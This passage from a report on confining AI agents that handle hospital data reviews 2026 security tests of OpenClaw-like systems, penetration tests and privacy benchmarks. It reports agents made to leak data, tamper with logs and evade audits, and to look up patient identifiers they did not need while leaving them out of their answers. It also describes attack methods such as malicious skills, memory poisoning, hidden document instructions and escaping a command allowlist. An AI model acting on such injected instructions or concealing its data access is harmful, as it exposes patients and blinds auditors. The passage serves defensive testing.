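| LLENS | In use: nsjail and a workspace for each user | In use: attached files only, and no outside connections | In use: tool calls in the conversation record | Weak: the system is in operation, but no test attacked it |
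| Connexin | Built: a container and token for each agent | Built: each agent's own messages, and no internet | Built: entries under a verified identity | Moderate: twelve kinds of scripted attack failed after the repair, with no live model |
| BNY's digital employees | In use: a login for each | In use: data divided by team | In use, according to the bank | Very weak: statements by the bank, a supplier and an analyst firm |
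| Credit checks described by Guda and colleagues | In use: service accounts with too much access | In use: extracted fields instead of whole documents | In use: tool calls that auditors could not match to cases | Moderate evidence of failure: a first-hand account from an unnamed institution |

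## How is agent confinement tested, and what do the tests show?

In a confinement test, testers try to make an agent do something its limits should prevent, then check whether it did. In tests published in 2026, a working sandbox stopped most attacks on the computer the agent ran on, but did much less to stop the agent from leaking data it was allowed to read. Most of these tests cover general-purpose agents, and those that include health records use invented ones.

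### What a sound test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to test the limit that keeps the discharge-summary agent inside one patient's folder. The testers first have to state what the attacker can do. An attacker who can only put text in a referral letter is weaker than one who can publish a skill, so a test against the weaker attacker gives little evidence of whether the limit would stop the stronger one.

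The testers should also assume that the attacker controls the model. If the testers hide an instruction in the letter and the model ignores it, the agent stays in its folder, but the test doesn't show whether the kernel would have stopped the agent from opening other folders. A more direct test replaces the model with a script that tries to open the other 599 inpatients' folders.

Test results have to come from a source the agent can't influence, such as the kernel's audit records, because an agent may leave a successful read out of its answer. Testers can also plant a unique marker, such as a fictional record number, in each forbidden file and search for it in everything the agent sends or saves. It makes sense to use both methods, because a marker search misses paraphrases and kernel records don't show the contents of permitted messages.

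Every run should start from the same clean state. Otherwise a note the agent saved during one attack could cause the next one to succeed, or a setting changed in one run could hide a weakness in another.

Finally, testers need to measure whether the agent can still do legitimate work, because blocking it from every file would prevent leaks but also stop it from writing a summary. The retrieval test of Yang and colleagues' hospital design measured useful work but not whether the limits held.

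### Sixteen attacks on four agent systems

Pirch and colleagues met most of these requirements in tests of four systems, each the most popular of its type on the code-sharing site GitHub: OpenClaw; the security-focused IronClaw; the deliberately small Nanobot; and NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a container. Their attacker knew the source code and default settings and could message the agent or supply a skill, but had no direct access to the computer.

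Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers restored to a saved state before every attack. eBPF programs in the kernel checked for the forbidden event. They had to track both the processes that the agent started and any container it requested from Docker, which runs under a different parent process. The researchers tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked.

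The table gives successful attacks out of those that applied to each system. Some didn't apply because the system lacked the feature under attack.

| Class of attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected commands and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Crossing between users, skills or memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reaching the agent's own code, settings and secrets on the host | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
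| Unauthorised messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Tampering with logs and evading audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default, and all five attacks on the host succeeded against it. Only 2 of 15 attempts succeeded against the other three systems, both because of small mistakes. IronClaw left its configuration open to change, and NemoClaw left its system prompt readable.

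The sandboxes did little to keep users apart. On all four systems, one user could obtain another's data, and an attacker could make the agent message a stranger. Sandboxing an agent doesn't separate users who share its context. Attackers could also alter the log files of every system except Nanobot.

These results are for the recommended default settings, and an expert might configure the systems more safely. Pirch and colleagues used direct attacks rather than complicated chains of attacks, so a system that resisted all 16 could still have other weaknesses. The totals don't rank the systems fairly, because four attacks didn't apply to IronClaw and nobody measured how much useful work each system could do.

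The main tests used one model, Qwen3.5-122B. When the researchers ran the same attacks with GPT-5.5, without adapting them to the new model, the number that succeeded fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw but only from 7 to 6 on IronClaw. The improvement on OpenClaw depended heavily on the model's refusals, and a simple prompt injection overcame one such refusal by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 16 successes with Qwen are therefore a better measure of OpenClaw's confinement than the 5 with GPT-5.5, though the drop shows how much Qwen's compliance had added to the damage from these particular attacks.

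### A larger benchmark of similar agents

Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested how results change with the system and the model. They ran 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw (a variant of OpenClaw with extra defences), using five models with each system.

Every task started in a new container that held fake credentials with unique markers. A program then searched nine places for the markers, including the agent's replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs. For attacks on memory, it checked whether a planted instruction survived a restart and changed the agent's later behaviour. The tests used the agents' real software and simulated only the outside Google services.

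Attacks succeeded in 20.2% of tasks for the safest combination and 69.7% for the weakest. These are the averages over the five models:

| Type of attack | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills and plugins | 68.0% | 64.2% | 24.8% |
| Altered memory or settings | 55.7% | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| Credentials leaking out | 42.6% | 42.6% | 30.5% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 53.6% | 51.6% | 45.0% |
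| All tasks | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

NemoClaw runs its gateway, the part that manages the agent, under one account and its tools under another, yet its overall rate was only 1.8 percentage points below OpenClaw's. The marked credentials were in the agent's own workspace, where its tools needed to work. The result is good evidence that splitting accounts achieves little without also restricting which files each account can access.

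Much of SeClaw's advantage comes from features it lacks. Malicious plugins, which load code directly into the runtime, succeeded every time on the other two systems, whatever the model. They never succeeded on SeClaw because it doesn't load plugins that come with skills. A hospital that doesn't need such plugins should remove them too. The benchmark scores only attacks, so it doesn't measure what users who need those plugins would lose.

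A defence can also shift a leak from one output to another. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, hidden instructions in documents succeeded in 58% of tasks on OpenClaw and 71% on SeClaw. Niu and colleagues attribute the rise to SeClaw's more structured tools. The model left credentials out of free text but entered the real values when a tool had a field for them. All three systems also masked credentials on the screen while writing them in full to a log file. Testers therefore have to recheck every output, including the log, after adding a defence.

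SeClaw's defences helped some models much more than others. They cut GPT-5.4's rate from 69.7% to 21.9%, but Claude Opus 4.6 was already at 21.9% on OpenClaw and improved by only one percentage point. A hospital that changes only its model should still repeat its tests.

### Counting harm and finished work together

*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can cooperate without sharing protected information or acting without approval. In each task, several people each have an agent with private files. The 124 tasks cover six fields, and each has one ordinary version and four versions with an attack, for 620 versions in total.

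Ten of the tasks are clinical. Agents for an attending physician, a specialist, a pharmacist, a nurse and an insurer coordinate a patient's case. Each agent has to share the information the others need for treatment or coverage and protect the rest. Eight models ran the tasks on OpenClaw in Docker containers. The researchers checked the final files and records to see whether the agents had finished the work. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged from the recorded messages and tool calls whether an attack had caused its intended harm.

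Across all six fields, 1,152 of 3,743 judged attacks succeeded, or 31%:

| | Attack succeeded | Attack did not succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents finished the task | 117 | 640 |
| Agents did not finish the task | 1,035 | 1,951 |

The agents finished their work while avoiding the harm in only 17% of these runs. A test that counted only failed attacks would also have passed another 1,951 runs in which the agents avoided the harm but didn't finish the work. A test that checked only for finished work would have missed the harm in 117 runs. In one of these, an agent completed a code review but passed protected details from its owner's private checklist to other agents.

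The clinical results are weak evidence of how agents would perform in hospitals, because the 50 clinical versions come from only ten cases and four in five include an attack. The models finished between 26% and 40% of these versions. The results do show that agents can fail at this kind of coordination often enough to make a low leak rate misleading by itself.

### What penetration testers found

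Penetration testers look for any way into a system and build on whatever they find, whereas a benchmark runs a fixed list of attacks. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on two commercial products, one that helps programmers find and fix bugs and one that lets customers build their own agents. On both, the testers managed to run their own commands on the computers that hosted the agents.

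The bug-fixing product allowed only shell commands on an approved list. Some of those commands could start other programs, so the list didn't confine the agent. Once inside the container, the testers could connect to an outside server and reach cloud storage that held copies of other code repositories. The developers had relied on users to approve each job, but an attacker could hide instructions in text that the model received but the user couldn't see.

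On the agent-building product, the container could also make unrestricted outgoing connections. Its storage kept files from earlier sessions, so one customer might have found another's data.

Existing monitoring did not flag the malicious activity, because it came from trusted internal services instead of an outside address. The developers' earlier systems ran predictable functions, so they could reasonably assume that internal activity was safe. That assumption does not hold for an agent that runs new code for each request.

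These tests don't give a failure rate, and two products can't represent all commercial agents. Eykholt and colleagues also had access to the first product's source code, which sped up their work. The tests are mainly useful for showing how one weakness leads to the next. A fixed test of the command list might have stopped once a forbidden command ran, and so missed that the container could also reach other customers' code.

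### Newer tests on health and financial data

Checking only an agent's answers can miss most of its unnecessary access to sensitive data. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave five models a tool that returned patients' names, addresses and other identifiers, along with tools that returned only clinical data. Five tasks, such as assessing kidney function, could be done without the identifiers, while four, such as checking a phone number, required them. The researchers ran 374,000 trials on 100 synthetic patients, varying how strictly the prompt restricted access and how hard the user pushed for it.

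Under the strictest written policy, three of the models still looked up identifiers in 1.3% to 6.7% of the trials that didn't need them. In 48% to 93% of these lookups, depending on the model, no identifier appeared in the answer, so the access was visible in the record of tool calls but not in the answer. *PrivacyPeek*, a benchmark from June 2026, also scores what an agent collects, counting irrelevant files, unnecessary fields and records from outside the task's period.

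Claude Opus 4.8 never made an unnecessary lookup, and GPT-5.5 made none under the two stricter policies. But under the milder of the two written restrictions, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the lookups that tasks required. *MedPriv-Bench* (2026) also found a trade-off between privacy and usefulness across nine models in medical question answering without agents.

Checking each lookup before it ran worked much better than the policy alone. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, hidden unnecessary access fell from 3.72% of trials to 0.02% when the same model reviewed its own requests. It fell to zero when Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed them or when a fixed rule allowed identifiers only for certain types of task. The fixed rule blocked no necessary lookups, while the two models blocked 1.25% and 0.57% of them.

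These are best-case figures, because the reviewers used the same definition of necessity that the researchers had used to label the tasks. The trials also didn't include instructions hidden in records. Even so, the fixed rule needs no judgement from a model, so a hospital's launcher could apply it by leaving the identifier tool out of any task that doesn't need that tool.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leak protected information during office work when the user never explicitly asks for it. Its 936 tasks draw on privacy laws, including HIPAA and two US laws on financial and credit data. Twelve combinations of model and agent software finished 94% to 99% of the tasks but leaked protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of them, so completion rates in these tests were a poor guide to how well the agents protected data.

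Guo and colleagues worded the requests to encourage oversharing and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, so the leak rates don't show how often agents leak in everyday use. Comparisons between the rates are more useful. Agents leaked credit card information in 17.1% of cases on average and personal preferences in 84.7%, so a test that searches only for card numbers would miss many leaks. Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code and 43.6% in OpenClaw, which suggests that the software around a model also affects how often it leaks.

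### What does a test with no breaches prove?

A test with no breaches can still be compatible with a high breach rate. If each trial has the same independent chance $p$ of a breach, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large $n$, this is close to $3/n$. The last column applies each bound to the example hospital's 43,800 summaries a year, assuming every summary carries the same risk as a test trial.

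| Trials, all without a breach | Upper bound on the breach rate | Breaches a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | About 27,700 |
| 106 | 2.8% | About 1,200 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 435 |
| 13,100 | 0.023% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but three trials are too few to distinguish a strong defence from a weak one. An attack that works one time in five would fail three times in a row 51% of the time, so some of the failed attacks in Pirch and colleagues' table might have worked on a fourth attempt.

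The row for 106 trials comes from WeClawArena, which recorded no successful privacy attacks in 106 attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 when GPT-5.2 was the judge. When Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge the same records, they counted three successful attacks, which raises the upper bound from 2.8% to about 7%. The formula doesn't account for breaches that the judge misses.

It also doesn't account for differences between tasks. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked on 32.5% of Guo and colleagues' tasks in the first run and on 46.0% in at least one of five runs. If every task had carried the same independent risk in each run, the second figure would have been 86%, so some tasks must be much more likely to leak than others. A hospital would therefore learn more about the risk across a ward by testing 300 different discharge summaries than by testing one summary 300 times.

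### Attackers who adapt

Even 300 varied trials cover only the attacks that the testers tried. If an attack works 1% of the time, an attacker who repeats it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker can also change the method after each failure, so the test has no fixed success rate to estimate.

IBM's testers found that the bug-fixing product made it easy to adapt attacks, because it gave detailed feedback even when an attack failed and anyone could practise on their own repository before attacking somebody else's. A hospital should let its testers adapt their attacks too, with full knowledge of the defences and permission to revise each attempt. It can also make adaptation harder for attackers by limiting repeated requests, alerting staff to refused ones, and telling outsiders little about why a request failed.

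### Configuration checks and formal proofs

When a limit doesn't depend on a model, a hospital can often check every case instead of a sample. A script can run under the agent's account, inside its sandbox, and try to open all 600 inpatients' folders. It should succeed for one and fail for the other 599. This check needs no error bound because the kernel returns the same result each time while the permissions stay the same. The launcher should repeat the check before each task, because a changed group or a new mount could alter the result.

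The check has to start from the access the hospital intended. OpenClaw can audit its own settings against a list of rules, but Eykholt and colleagues warn that such an audit may miss a valid setting that the user didn't intend. OpenClaw's permissions can apply to the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and people can easily misunderstand which takes priority. A setting that lets an agent open every patient's folder on the ward may break no general rule, but trying to open a second patient's folder would reveal the problem immediately.

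A formal proof can go further by showing that a property holds for every sequence of actions in an exact description of the system. Suppose the property is that text from one patient's folder never reaches another patient's agent. If both agents can write to a shared template folder, each permission looks harmless on its own, but a proof tool could find the sequence in which one agent copies a note into a template and the other reads it. Once the hospital makes the templates read-only, the proof might succeed, and it would then also cover attackers who change their methods in response to defenses.

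The proof holds only if the description matches the software that runs and the trusted computing base works correctly. The property being proved must also have an exact definition, which is possible for "the agent never opens another patient's folder" but not for "the summary contains only what the next clinic needs."

Outsiders also have to be able to inspect the proof. OpenClaw's developers listed formal verification among the defences for its sessions, tools, network and file access. Eykholt and colleagues found that the repository for this work was no longer available and could not establish what the verification had covered, so a hospital can't count it as evidence.
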